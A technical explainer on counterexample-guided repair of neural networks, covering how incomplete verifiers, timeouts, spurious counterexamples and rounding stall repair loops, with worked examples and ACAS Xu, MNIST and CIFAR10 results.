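# When neural network repair loops stall: incomplete verifiers, timeouts and spurious counterexamples

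## The repair loop and the answers a verifier can give

Neural network repair means changing a trained network so that it provably meets a formal requirement it previously violated. The requirement usually covers a whole region of inputs, such as every encounter between two aircraft within a certain range of distances and speeds. Because the region contains infinitely many inputs, testing can find violations but cannot prove that there are none. Repair methods therefore combine two programs. A verifier analyses the whole region and tries either to prove the requirement or to find an input that violates it, called a counterexample. A training procedure then adjusts the network's weights until the network meets the requirement on all the counterexamples found so far. These two steps alternate in a repair loop, which much of the literature calls counterexample-guided repair.

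The repair loop runs smoothly as long as each verification produces either a proof or a real input that violates the specification. Many verifications produce neither, since the verifier may run out of time, return "unknown", or report a violation that exists only in its simplified model of the network.

### A specification and its satisfaction function

A standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It originally stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, and its developers explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that total under 3 MB. Each network takes five numbers that describe an encounter (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two speeds) and computes a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the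 lowest score. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks and tried to verify them.

Under their property φ2, "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated advisory when an intruder is far away and much slower than the system's own aircraft. Like any specification, φ2 has two parts, a set X of allowed inputs and a condition on the output. In X, the distance input is at least 55,947.691, the own speed is at least 1,145, the intruder's speed is at most 60, and the angles are free. Each network was built for a limited range of inputs, which supplies the missing bounds, so X is a bounded box. The output condition is that the score y₁ of "clear of conflict" must not exceed the largest of the other four scores.

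A satisfaction function f turns this condition into a number. For φ2, Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, use

f(y) = max(y₂, y₃, y₄, y₅) − y₁.

If "clear of conflict" scores 3 and the highest other score is 5, f is 2 and the network behaves as required. If "clear of conflict" scores 6, f is −1 and the input is a counterexample. A tie gives 0, which still satisfies the property. The maximum has to leave out y₁. The appendix of a later paper on the same loop takes the maximum over all five outputs, and read literally, that formula can never go below 0, so every network would pass.

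Other conditions are converted in the same way. A bound such as "y₁ is at most 1,500" becomes 1,500 − y₁, an "or" between conditions becomes a maximum, and an "and" becomes a minimum. Only the sign of f has a fixed meaning, because multiplying f by ten gives an equally valid satisfaction function. A violation of −0.1 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the outputs.

Katz and colleagues found violations of φ2 on 35 of the 36 networks they checked. These violations do not indicate a live hazard, because the behaviour later turned out to be acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The property remains popular in repair research because so many networks violate it.

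### The loop as an optimisation problem

Write N(x; θ) for the output of the network on input x when its weights and biases are θ. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, state repair as follows:

minimise J(θ) subject to f(N(x; θ)) ≥ 0 for every x in X.

Here J measures how much the repair harms the network's ordinary performance. It may be the original training loss, or the distance between the new parameters and the old ones. There is one constraint for each allowed input, hence infinitely many, and no training procedure can handle them directly. The loop replaces them with a finite list that grows:

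1. Start with the trained network and an empty list of counterexamples.
2. Verify: search X for an input at which f(N(x; θ)) is below 0.
3. If the verifier proves that no such input exists, stop and accept the network.
4. Otherwise add the new counterexample to the list.
5. Retrain: minimise J(θ) subject to f(N(xᵢ; θ)) ≥ 0 for the stored counterexamples x₁, …, x_N only. Then go back to step 2.

Step 5 is the full repair problem with only N of its constraints. The loop keeps old counterexamples because retraining against the newest one alone could bring back an earlier failure. Verification is also an optimisation problem, which minimises f(N(x; θ)) over inputs x in X with the weights θ held fixed. The network satisfies the specification exactly when that minimum is at least 0.

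The retraining step rarely enforces its constraints exactly. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues add a penalty to the ordinary training loss, equal to a weight μᵢ times max(0, −f) at each stored counterexample. Only counterexamples that the network still gets wrong add to the loss, each in proportion to its violation. All weights start at 1. After each round of training, the procedure doubles the weight of every counterexample that persists, and it trains again until none does. This can fail or take very long regardless of what the verifier does.

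Boetius and colleagues show that if the loop stops with a proof, the accepted network solves the full problem and not only the finite one. The proof in step 3 establishes that the network meets all the constraints. The network also minimises J under a subset of those constraints, and adding the rest cannot make a lower value of J available. This optimality result assumes that retraining found a minimum, which penalty training does not ensure. The safety result does not need that assumption, because it rests entirely on the last call to the verifier, however retraining produced the network.

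### Five possible answers

Step 2 of the idealised loop has two outcomes. Real verifiers have at least five.

- *Proved*: f is at least 0 on all of X. Tools that search for violations often print this as UNSAT, meaning that the query "is there a violating input?" has no solution.
- *Genuine counterexample*: a concrete input in X on which the real network has f below 0. Anyone can check it by running the network once.
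- *Candidate violation*: an output value that breaks the condition and that the verifier's approximation permits, with no input yet known to produce it.
- *Unknown*: the analysis ended without a proof and without a counterexample.
- *Timeout*: the clock stopped the analysis first.

Candidate violations come from over-approximation. Instead of the exact set of outputs that the network can produce on X, many verifiers compute a larger set of simpler shape that contains it. If the larger set is entirely safe, the real one is too, and the property is proved. If it overlaps the unsafe side, the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce any of the outputs in the overlap. Demarchi and Guidotti (2022), in *Counter-Example Guided Abstract Refinement for Verification of Neural Networks*, describe how their tool NeVer2 handles this case. It draws a point from the overlap and searches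 for an input that produces it, by sampling random inputs around a starting point, keeping the one whose output is closest, and repeating. If the search finds an allowed input whose real output lies in the overlap, that input is a genuine counterexample. If the search fails, the tool treats the candidate as spurious and uses it to decide where to refine the approximation. However, a failed random search does not prove that no such input exists, so some candidates stay undecided.

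"Unknown" and "timeout" overlap in practice, and the label often depends on which time limit is reached first. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues verified with ERAN, which returns UNKNOWN when it reaches its internal time limit. They kept the default for that limit and set a separate three-hour limit for each repair. Their method solved 28 of 36 ACAS Xu repair problems, ended in UNKNOWN on two and hit the three-hour limit on six. With a longer internal limit, the two UNKNOWN cases might have been solved or timed out instead. The annual competition for these tools scores "unknown" and "timeout" the same. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout, a crash or an "unknown" earns 0. Those rules favor returning "unknown"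 when a result is in doubt, but that answer is less useful to a repair loop because it supplies no input to store.

Neither answer is evidence that the network is unsafe. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* for controllers that steer a physical system over many time steps. Their repair procedure can explicitly return UNKNOWN, for example when it has traced a possible failure back to the starting states without finding a safe alternative course. A safe course may still exist, because the procedure over-approximates the system's motion and may try only some of the available actions.

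### Which verifier gives which answer

Most networks in this literature consist of linear layers with ReLU units between them. A ReLU leaves a positive input unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. Once the sign of every ReLU's input is fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can find the minimum of a linear f. But there can be too many combinations of signs to check one by one, up to 2³⁰⁰ for an ACAS Xu network, which has 300 ReLUs.

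Exact solvers work through these combinations, skipping as many as they can. Reluplex extends the simplex method of linear programming with rules that repair inconsistent ReLUs one at a time, and it splits into the two cases only when a ReLU keeps needing repair. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs settled all the others. Such a solver is complete, meaning that given enough time it always ends in a proof or a genuine counterexample, but it can take a long time. Reluplex proved the property that bounds the "clear of conflict" score for 41 of 45 networks, taking about 2.7 hours each on average, and timed out on the other four.

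Interval and linear bound methods are incomplete. They push a simple description of X through the network layer by layer, which is fast, and compute a lower bound on f. A bound of at least 0 proves the property, but a bound below 0 gives at most a candidate violation, which many tools report as "unknown".

Branch and bound combines the two ideas. It computes a quick bound, and where that bound is too weak, it splits the input region or a ReLU into cases and bounds each case separately. The smaller pieces give tighter bounds, and the tool can also find a counterexample by running the real network on concrete points during the search. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, combines linear bounds with branch and bound.

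Falsifiers search for violations with gradient descent or another optimiser and do not attempt a proof. Any counterexample they return is genuine, since they evaluate the real network, but failing to find one is weak evidence that the network satisfies the property. When Boetius and colleagues ran a gradient-based falsifier on ACAS Xu networks that were known to violate φ2, it generally found no counterexample.

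| Kind of verifier | Can prove the specification | Can return a genuine counterexample | Result when it settles nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | yes | yes | timeout |
| Branch and bound | yes | yes | timeout, or "unknown" at an internal limit |
| Interval or linear bounds | yes, if the bounds are tight enough | no | candidate violation or "unknown" |
| Falsifier | no | yes | nothing found |

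Complete verifiers also differ in which counterexample they return. An early-exit verifier returns the first one it finds, however slight the violation. An optimal verifier keeps searching until it finds the most-violating counterexample, the input at which f is lowest. Boetius and colleagues obtained both kinds of verifier from ERAN by changing when the search stops. Most available tools are early-exit verifiers.

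Every "yes" in the table depends on rounding errors not changing the result. Reluplex uses floating-point numbers for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding error are not a guarantee. Counterexamples are easier to check than proofs, and the competition's organisers re-run each reported input on the network.

### A worked example of over-approximation

Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two ReLUs and one adjustable number b:

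y = b − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

The requirement is y ≥ 0, so f is y. At most one of the two ReLUs is active for any x, and their sum is |x|. The output is therefore b − |x|. Its minimum is b − 1, at both ends of the interval, so the network is safe exactly when b ≥ 1.

Interval arithmetic tracks only the range of each quantity, so it does not account for ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) sharing an input. Both lie between 0 and 1, so subtracting them from b gives a range for y from b − 2 to b. The lower end is too low by 1, because reaching it would require both ReLUs to equal 1, which means x = 1 and x = −1 at the same time.

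At b = 1.5 the true minimum is 0.5 and the network is safe with room to spare. The interval bound is −0.5, and the verifier reports a possible violation that no input can produce. At b = 0.5 the bound is −1.5, and this time the network really is unsafe: x = 1 gives y = −0.5. The verifier's answer is of the same kind in both cases. Interval arithmetic proves safety only from b = 2 upwards, and between 1 and 2 it raises a false alarm about a safe network. (Adjusting b until the alarm stops is a form of repair, with a cost of its own.)

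Splitting the input at 0 removes the error. On the half from −1 to 0, ReLU(x) is exactly 0 and only ReLU(−x) varies, so y is at least b − 1. The other half gives the same bound by symmetry. These two short calculations prove that the network with b = 1.5 is safe. Splitting at 0.8 instead would not prove this, because both ReLUs still vary on the piece from −1 to 0.8, and the lower bound there, b − 1.8, is negative at b = 1.5.

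Linear bounds avoid the false alarm without any split. Demarchi and Guidotti use the common triangle relaxation, which encloses the graph of a ReLU in the smallest triangle that contains it. For inputs between −1 and 1, the upper edge of the triangle is the line (z + 1)/2, where z is the ReLU's input. So ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x, so the sum is at most 1, which gives the exact bound b − 1. The false alarm therefore came from the intervals, not from over-approximation in general. Triangles are also imprecise, since at z = 0 they allow any output up to 0.5 where the real ReLU gives 0. In networks with many layers, this slack can accumulate until linear bounds raise false alarms too.

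### Two meanings of "sound"

Readers will find conflicting terminology in the literature. A proof method is normally called "sound" if it never proves a false statement, so its lower bound on f must not exceed any value that the network attains. Interval arithmetic is sound in this sense, even though it raises false alarms.

Boetius and colleagues call a falsifier, a program that searches for counterexamples, sound if it computes valid *upper* bounds on the minimum of f, and complete if it is guaranteed to find a counterexample whenever one exists. It computes these bounds by evaluating the real network at concrete inputs. With b = 1.5, a falsifier that tries x = 0.2 obtains y = 1.3, which is a valid upper bound on the minimum. The falsifier is therefore sound by their definition, although it has proved nothing about the other inputs. The interval result of −0.5 is a valid lower bound but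 not a valid upper bound, since the true minimum is 0.5.

They reserve the word "verifier" for a searcher that is both sound and complete, which excludes the incomplete methods in the table above. Their theorems about the repair loop therefore apply only to sound and complete verifiers. In their algorithm, each verification ends either in acceptance or in a real input to store, with no branch for "unknown".

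## How a verifier's answer can leave the loop without progress

A repair loop stalls when it keeps running, or keeps repeating one query, without ever producing a network that the verifier accepts. This can happen even when every verification returns a real input to store. Four kinds of answer can cause a stall: a genuine counterexample that violates the specification only slightly, a spurious counterexample, no counterexample at all, and a violation so close to zero that training and verification compute different signs for it.

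### Slight violations

Boetius and colleagues use a model with a single adjustable number θ to prove that genuine counterexamples are not enough to guarantee a successful repair. The model outputs θ − x for inputs x between 0 and 1, and this output must be at least 0, so f = θ − x. The performance measure J is |θ|, so retraining picks the θ closest to 0 that satisfies the stored constraints. The model meets the specification exactly when θ is at least 1, so the best repair is θ = 1.

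Training without counterexamples gives θ = 0, and every input above 0 violates the specification. Suppose an early-exit verifier returns x = 1/6. Retraining raises θ to 1/6 and no further, because a larger θ would increase J. Inputs above 1/6 still fail, and the verifier returns 1/4. Retraining raises θ to 1/4, and the verifier returns 3/10. The counterexample in round N is 1/2 − 1/(N + 2).

| Round | θ before the round | Counterexample returned | f at that input | Lowest f on all inputs |
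|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/6 | −1/6 | −1 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/4 | −1/12 | −5/6 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 3/10 | −1/20 | −3/4 |
| 4 | 3/10 | 1/3 | −1/30 | −7/10 |
| 100 | 0.4901 | 0.4902 | −0.0001 | −0.51 |

θ approaches 1/2 and never gets there, let alone to 1. Nothing in the run looks broken, since every counterexample is genuine, every retraining succeeds and no answer repeats. The reported violations even shrink towards 0, which could pass for a repair that is nearly finished, while the worst violation stays above 1/2.

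An optimal verifier ends the run after one removal. It returns the most-violating counterexample, x = 1, where f is −1. Retraining sets θ to 1, which raises the lowest value of f to 0, so the verifier accepts the model.

The sequence towards 1/2 is hand-picked, and a real verifier is unlikely to follow it, but less contrived choices can also make the loop run forever. If the verifier always returned the midpoint between θ and 1, θ would pass through 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8 and approach 1 without reaching it. That model at least becomes almost safe, so training with a small margin or accepting models within a small tolerance would end the run.

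There is some evidence of the same problem in practice from a neighbouring field. In *Counterexample Guided Synthesis of Switched Controllers for Reach-While-Stay Properties*, Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan (2015) searched for control Lyapunov functions. These are functions of a system's state whose value a suitable control action can always lower, which proves that the system can reach its goal. The loop is the same, except that the unknowns are the coefficients of a polynomial instead of the weights of a network. One solver proposes coefficients that work at all stored states, and another looks for a state where they fail. The first version collected a prohibitively large number of states and failed on most benchmarks, because successive answers were nearly identical. The second solver could not search for the worst violation, so they required a violation of at least γ and lowered γ step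 by step until the solver found a state or γ reached 0.

In experiments on neural networks, however, Boetius and colleagues saw no exceedingly long runs with either kind of verifier. On their ACAS Xu networks and on a network that classifies handwritten digits, repair more often took fewer rounds with the optimal verifier, but each round took longer, and repair with the early-exit verifier usually finished first. Within a limit of three hours per network, the loop repaired all 34 ACAS Xu networks with the early-exit verifier and 28 with the optimal one. The other six runs timed out. Requiring the most-violating counterexample can therefore replace one cause of stalling with another, namely timeouts. Boetius and colleagues leave it to future work to explain why early-exit verifiers do so well despite the negative theorem.

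Storing some of a slight counterexample's neighbours as well is a way to get more out of it with less computation. The loop in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) samples points near each counterexample to encourage the network to learn smooth behaviour around it instead of fitting one point. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023) does the same because each call to the verifier takes a lot of computation and yields a single counterexample, and points close to it are likely to fail as well. In the θ − x example, a cloud of points of fixed width would soon include inputs above 1/2, and θ would move past the value at which the hand-picked sequence gets stuck.

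### Spurious counterexamples

A spurious counterexample can stop the loop completely. The network y = b − |x| from the worked example of over-approximation is safe when b ≥ 1, but the interval bound, b − 2, proves this only when b ≥ 2. Suppose b starts at 0.5, retraining changes b as little as possible, and the verifier returns an input as a counterexample whenever its bound is negative.

In round 1 the bound is −1.5 and the verifier reports x = 1. The real output there is −0.5, so the counterexample is genuine, and retraining raises b to 1, which makes the network safe. In round 2 the bound is −1 and the verifier reports x = 1 again, but the real output is now 0, which satisfies the requirement. The penalty max(0, −f) is therefore 0 whatever its weight, so retraining leaves b at 1. Round 3 repeats the query on the unchanged network, and the verifier reports x = 1 again.

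A larger margin would not help. At b = 1.5, the real output at x = 1 is 0.5, but the verifier still reports a violation. The penalty is constant wherever f is positive, so its gradient there is 0 and does not show which way to move b.

*Inductive Certificate Synthesis for Control Design* (Ravanbakhsh, 2018) describes both effects for a loop built on dReal, a solver for nonlinear formulas. When dReal searches for a violation, it reports either that none exists or that one exists if the formula may shift by a small amount δ. In the second case, the state it returns may not violate the original condition. According to Ravanbakhsh, such a spurious state can keep the loop running after it has found a solution or, worse, leave the set of remaining candidates unchanged, so that the loop makes no progress. Both problems occur in round 2 of the example with b.

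Neither effect leads to a false acceptance, but they do waste time and cause the loop to miss solutions. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan point out that their procedure can fail to recognise a solution but will not return a wrong one, because it accepts a candidate only when dReal rules out every violation.

In many real implementations, the loop doesn't come to a complete standstill. Some keep training on the ordinary loss even when the network satisfies every stored counterexample, so the weights change slightly between rounds. The verifier's next report may then differ, and its approximation may even succeed on the changed network. However, the spurious counterexample doesn't influence the direction of those changes, so any such success is due to chance.

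Running the network once on a reported counterexample shows whether it is spurious. If it is, the loop can discard it but is left with no input to store, just as if the verifier had answered "unknown".

### Unknown answers and timeouts

When the verifier returns "unknown" or times out, it adds no new counterexamples to the list. The current network already handles the ones on the list, so retraining on them makes no progress. The loop has to do something else, such as repeating the query, skipping the property or rejecting the network.

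*Repeating* the query with the same settings normally gives the same result, unless the verifier makes random choices or the machine was unusually busy. A longer time limit can help if the verifier is complete. Suppose a query needs time T, and the loop starts with a limit below T and doubles it after every timeout. The failed attempts together take less than 2T, so the query takes less than 3T in all. But nobody knows T beforehand, and it may be longer than anyone is prepared to wait. With an incomplete verifier, extra time may change nothing. For example, interval arithmetic finishes at once on the network with b = 1.5 and always gives the bound −0.5.

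*Skipping* the property lets the loop continue with the others. The final network is then proved to satisfy those properties, but the skipped one may or may not hold. The skipped property is worth trying again at the end, because later rounds change the weights and may make it easier to prove. Changing the weights also invalidates earlier proofs, so the last round has to verify every property again.

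*Rejecting* the network never lets an unproved one through, but it also throws away safe ones such as b = 1.5. Many tools in effect reject the network by ending the whole run. *Fossil 2.0* (2023), a tool that trains small neural networks as certificates for dynamical systems, repeats its loop until it has a proof or reaches a timeout. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues also cap the number of repair steps, which can end the run even when each verification finishes in time.

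A single verification can use up the whole time budget early on. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan ran their loop on 20 benchmarks with a one-hour limit for each. They report two timeouts and attribute both to dReal, but their results table marks three benchmarks as failed. Two of the three failed runs had reached only their fourth round, and the other was still in its first. More rounds or better counterexamples would not have helped a run that was still waiting for one answer from the verifier.

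How long a verification takes depends partly on what retraining produced. In *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models*, training often yields expressions with unreasonably small coefficients, around 10⁻⁸, which can slow the solver and with it the whole procedure. The tool therefore rounds the expressions before verification, so the proof covers the version it returns. Boetius and colleagues noticed a related effect with SpecAttack, a falsifier based on global optimisation. Using it to find counterexamples sometimes made the last calls to the verifier slower. These observations suggest retraining from a different starting point as another way out of a timeout, though nothing guarantees that the next network will be easier to verify.

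### Disagreement at the boundary

Retraining tends to leave f at exactly 0 on some stored counterexamples. The performance measure favours the network's old behaviour, which the constraints rule out, so the best compromise usually only just satisfies a constraint. In the θ − x example, θ always ends up equal to the largest stored counterexample. When f is exactly 0, even a tiny numerical error can change whether the constraint counts as satisfied.

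To see how this can stall the loop, keep the model θ − x but let the inputs run from 0 to 0.7, so that x = 0.7 is the worst input. Suppose that training works with 32-bit numbers and the verifier with 64-bit numbers, which are more precise. Starting from θ = 0, the run goes as follows:

1. The verifier returns x = 0.7. The nearest 32-bit number is about 0.699999988, so training stores that value and sets θ equal to it. In 32-bit arithmetic f is exactly 0, and training stops.
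2. The verifier computes 0.699999988 − 0.7, which is about −0.000000012, and returns x = 0.7 again.
3. Training converts 0.7 to 0.699999988, finds that f is 0 and changes nothing. The next verification repeats the previous one.

The optimal verifier doesn't help here because x = 0.7 is already the most-violating counterexample. From this point, the run looks like the one with the spurious counterexample, although it involves no over-approximation. Whether the counterexample is genuine depends on the arithmetic the finished model will use. The model commits the violation with 64-bit inputs, but not with 32-bit inputs and weights, because then it never receives 0.7 itself. In a network with many layers, the two programs may also add the same terms in a different order, and small differences can build up.

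A solver with a tolerance δ can fail to confirm a condition that holds exactly, whatever parameters are chosen. A control Lyapunov function must be 0 at the target state and positive everywhere else. Its values approach 0 near the target, so for any δ, a shift of δ would make the condition fail at some states. Ravanbakhsh notes that a solver like dReal would therefore report a possible violation for every candidate function, correct or not. A loop built directly on that check could never accept anything. He uses the solver for other kinds of certificate, whose conditions apply on closed and bounded regions.

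The usual remedies are to train to a value slightly above 0 or to accept values slightly below 0. Accepting values below 0 weakens what is proved, but training to a stricter value does not, because the verifier still checks that f is at least 0 on every allowed input. Rounding can also make a verifier "prove" a property that the network violates, which is more dangerous than a stall.

### Termination with an ideal verifier

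It is not obvious that the loop stops after finitely many rounds, even if the verifier is exact, always finishes and always returns the most-violating counterexample, and retraining always finds a minimum of J under the stored constraints. Boetius and colleagues settled the question for some classes of problem.

| Model under repair | Allowed inputs | Counterexamples | Does the loop always stop? |
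|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, linear support vector machine, network without nonlinear units; linear specification | closed polytope, such as a box | most-violating | yes |
| Single ReLU or sigmoid neuron; linear specification | box | most-violating, at a corner where possible | yes |
| Neural network | bounded set | most-violating | open |
| Neural network | unbounded set | most-violating | no |
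| Any of these | any | arbitrary, from an early-exit verifier | no |

A "no" means that some problem in the class has a run that never ends. It does not mean that most runs fail.

For linear models, the loop always stops if the verifier returns a corner where f is lowest. Such a corner exists because a linear function on a box or another polytope reaches its minimum at a corner. There are only finitely many corners, so if the loop keeps running, the verifier eventually returns one that is already on the list. Retraining has made f at least 0 at every stored input, including this corner. Since f is lowest there, it is at least 0 everywhere and the loop stops. The number of removals therefore cannot exceed the number of corners, which is 32 for a box with five inputs. The model θ − x belongs to this class, with corners 0 and 1, so its endless run came entirely from the verifier's choice of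 counterexamples.

A single ReLU or sigmoid neuron is not linear, but its output only rises or only falls as one input increases and the others stay fixed. From any input that minimizes f over the box, we can therefore move each coordinate in turn to one of its bounds without raising f, and so reach a corner that also minimizes f. If the verifier returns such corners, the argument for linear models also applies here.

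This reasoning fails with only two ReLUs. The function |x| + b, which is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + b, is lowest at x = 0, in the middle of its interval. In a larger network, the lowest point can lie anywhere in the box and move whenever the weights change, so no finite list of points is guaranteed to contain all the counterexamples.

For unbounded inputs, Boetius and colleagues construct a run that gets worse with every round. In its simplest version, x can be any real number, there is one parameter θ, and

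f = max(0, θ − x) + max(0, −θ) − 1.

The cost J is max(0, −θ), so J is 0 for every θ of at least 0. None of these values is safe, because f is −1 at every x of θ or more. The only optimal repair is θ = −1, where J is 1. Suppose the loop starts at θ = 0 and the verifier returns x = 0, one of the worst inputs. Retraining can remove this counterexample while keeping J at 0 by raising θ to 1. The verifier then returns x = 1, retraining raises θ to 2, and both numbers keep growing forever, which moves θ further from the solution. The example extends to a network with two parameters, for which some runs stop and others do not.

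Training by gradient descent would fail earlier, at the retraining step, because f is flat around the worst inputs and its gradient is no help in removing the counterexample. All the termination theorems assume that this step succeeds.

The open row of the table matters most in practice, because the ACAS Xu properties and the usual robustness requirements for image classifiers all have bounded input sets. Results from program synthesis do not settle it, because they cover only finite input sets. Ravanbakhsh explains that the loop always stops on a finite set, since every genuine counterexample is new and there are only finitely many. On a continuous set, the loop is not guaranteed to stop, even with exact solvers. A computer can represent only finitely many inputs, but five 32-bit inputs allow up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, so this limit is too large to be useful.

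Later work has repeated the 2023 result without finding a way to guarantee termination. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) states that termination is not guaranteed in general. In 2026, Kresse and colleagues cite Boetius and colleagues for the point that repair by fine-tuning does not guarantee termination or progress.

They do prove that their own procedure always terminates, though sometimes with the answer UNKNOWN. But they work in a different setting, where the controllers divide the possible states into finitely many cells and assign one action to each cell. A repair keeps a cell's action or replaces it with one from a finite set, and leaves the rest of the controller unchanged. The paper also proves that a variant that exhaustively searches the available actions finds a repair whenever the over-approximation of the system's motion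 can confirm one.

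## Using only genuine counterexamples

One response to a stall is to retrain only on genuine counterexamples, without changing the loop's acceptance test. The loop stores an input only if the real network fails on it, and it searches for inputs that give as much information as possible about the violation. The rationale is that only real violations give retraining a useful direction, and forcing a change at a spurious counterexample could break behaviour that was already correct.

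### Checking each reported input

Witness checking means running the real network on every reported input before storing it, and confirming that the input lies in X. The check adds almost no time, because running the network once is far faster than a verification.

The check should use the training code's number format. In the example whose inputs end at 0.7, the check would give f = 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, showing in round 2 that retraining cannot correct this input. If a second run in the verifier's format gives f below 0, the two programs round differently. Otherwise, the verifier's approximation probably produced a spurious violation.

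Since 2022 the annual verification competition has used a standard format for counterexamples, which makes such checks easy to automate. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists 437 results from one tool, SobolBox, that were incorrect or lacked a counterexample. In the longer term, the organisers want to require solvers to support each answer of "proved" with a proof that others can check.

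### Refining the approximation

Discarding a spurious counterexample does not settle whether the network is safe. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a method from the verification of hardware and software, uses the discarded input to improve the approximation. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) describes the general procedure for neural networks:

1. Build a smaller, abstract network that over-approximates the real one, so that any proof about it also holds for the real network.
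2. Verify the abstract network. If it satisfies the specification, stop with a proof.
3. Otherwise run the real network on the counterexample. If the real network fails too, return the input as genuine.
4. If the real network behaves correctly, use the input to make the abstract network more precise, and go back to step 2.

All of this happens within one verification, while the weights of the real network stay fixed. The abstract network usually comes from merging neurons that push the output in the same direction. Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1, three ReLUs and the requirement y ≥ 0:

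y = 2.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(0.8x) − ReLU(1 − x).

On this interval y equals 1.5 − 0.8x, so its lowest value is 0.7 and the network is safe. ReLU(x + 1) is at least as large as each of the three ReLUs, so replacing all three with it gives an abstract network that never outputs more than the real one:

y′ = 2.5 − 3·ReLU(x + 1).

At x = 1 the abstract output is −3.5 and the real output is 0.7, so this counterexample is spurious. At that input the merged neuron has the value 2, while the original neurons have the values 1, 0.8 and 0. The third neuron differs most from its replacement, so refinement separates it from the other two. ReLU(x) is large enough to stand in for both of those, and the new abstract network is

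y″ = 2.5 − 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(1 − x) = 1.5 − x.

Its lowest value is 0.5, which proves the real network safe. The proof needed two neurons instead of three, and a similar reduction in a large network could save much more.

*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) uses this kind of comparison, along with the edge weights, to choose which neuron to separate. One separation may not remove a spurious counterexample, so the framework may have to apply several in a row. *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) reports the same limit for its own strategy. A verifier can therefore report the same spurious input again after a refinement, even though the network it checks is now more precise.

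Other methods refine the bounds instead of the network. *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (2020) starts from the overlap between the approximate outputs and the unsafe ones. It adds the assumption that the output is unsafe to the linear constraints that describe the approximation, then uses linear programming to tighten the range of each input and of each ReLU whose sign is undecided. This helps with the network y = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which interval arithmetic could not prove safe. If y were negative, the two ReLUs would have to add up to more than 1.5. Neither can exceed 1, so both would have to be above 0.5. That would require both x > 0.5 and x < −0.5, which is impossible, so the false alarm is ruled out without any split.

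Branch and bound refines its analysis by splitting the problem into pieces, and the order in which it examines them affects how soon it finds a genuine counterexample. The tool Oliva, from *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025), starts with the pieces that look most likely to contain one. If that ranking is inaccurate, the search can get stuck in one part of the tree, so a variant modelled on simulated annealing also explores less promising parts. Examining the likeliest pieces first suits a repair loop, because every round before the last should find a genuine counterexample.

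### Searching before verifying

A loop can postpone expensive verification until a cheap search has run out of violations. SpecRepair, the method of Bauer-Marquart and colleagues, works in this order:

1. For each property, a global optimiser looks for the lowest value of f over the allowed inputs.
2. If the optimiser finds values below 0, retraining removes those counterexamples and step 1 runs again.
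3. If it finds none, the verifier ERAN checks the whole input set.
4. A proof ends the run. If ERAN finds a counterexample that the optimiser missed, the loop returns to retraining.

Most runs need the verifier only once. The optimiser could stop at the first negative value, but Bauer-Marquart and colleagues let it continue to the minimum because they found that more severe violations led to more successful repairs.

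The tests used three benchmarks: ACAS Xu, MNIST and CIFAR10. For ACAS Xu, 33 of the 36 problems concern property φ2. MNIST contains images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR10 contains small colour photographs of objects. For both image sets, the requirement was that changing every pixel by up to 0.03 not change the classification.

| Benchmark | Problems | Repaired | Failed | Unknown | Timeout | Median running time |
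|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 36 | 28 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 573 s |
| MNIST | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 164 s |
| CIFAR10 | 100 | 88 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4,270 s |

All 28 successful ACAS Xu repairs concern φ2. Of the other three problems, one ended in "unknown" and two timed out, including the only one that combined five properties. The ACAS Xu results are therefore mainly evidence about φ2. On MNIST, the method repaired ten groups of 10 images and three of four groups of 25.

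SpecRepair's results against other repair tools are mixed. nRepair takes its counterexamples from a verifier and adds a modified copy of the network to handle them. On ACAS Xu, it repaired 29 networks in a median of 10 seconds, but the repaired networks chose the same advisory as the originals on only 87.6% of sampled inputs, against 99.5% for SpecRepair. A tool that asks a solver to compute new weights directly timed out on every ACAS Xu problem. DL2, which builds the specification into the training loss and has no verification step of its own, produced only 3 safe ACAS Xu networks and 10 safe MNIST networks. On CIFAR10, however, ERAN proved all 100 of DL2's networks safe, 12 more than for SpecRepair, although DL2 took about six times as long and its networks were less accurate (61.8% against 69.6%). Searching for counterexamples before attempting a proof is a practical way to obtain provably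 safe networks, but these results do not show that it always produces more of them than other methods.

### Slight against severe violations

For a model with one parameter, an early-exit verifier can keep the loop running forever where the most-violating counterexample ends it at once. Boetius and colleagues tested whether this difference matters in practice. They repaired four groups of networks:

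- *MNIST*: 50 repairs of a small image classifier. Each repair had to make it robust on a different group of 25 training images.
- *ACAS Xu*: 34 networks that violated φ2.
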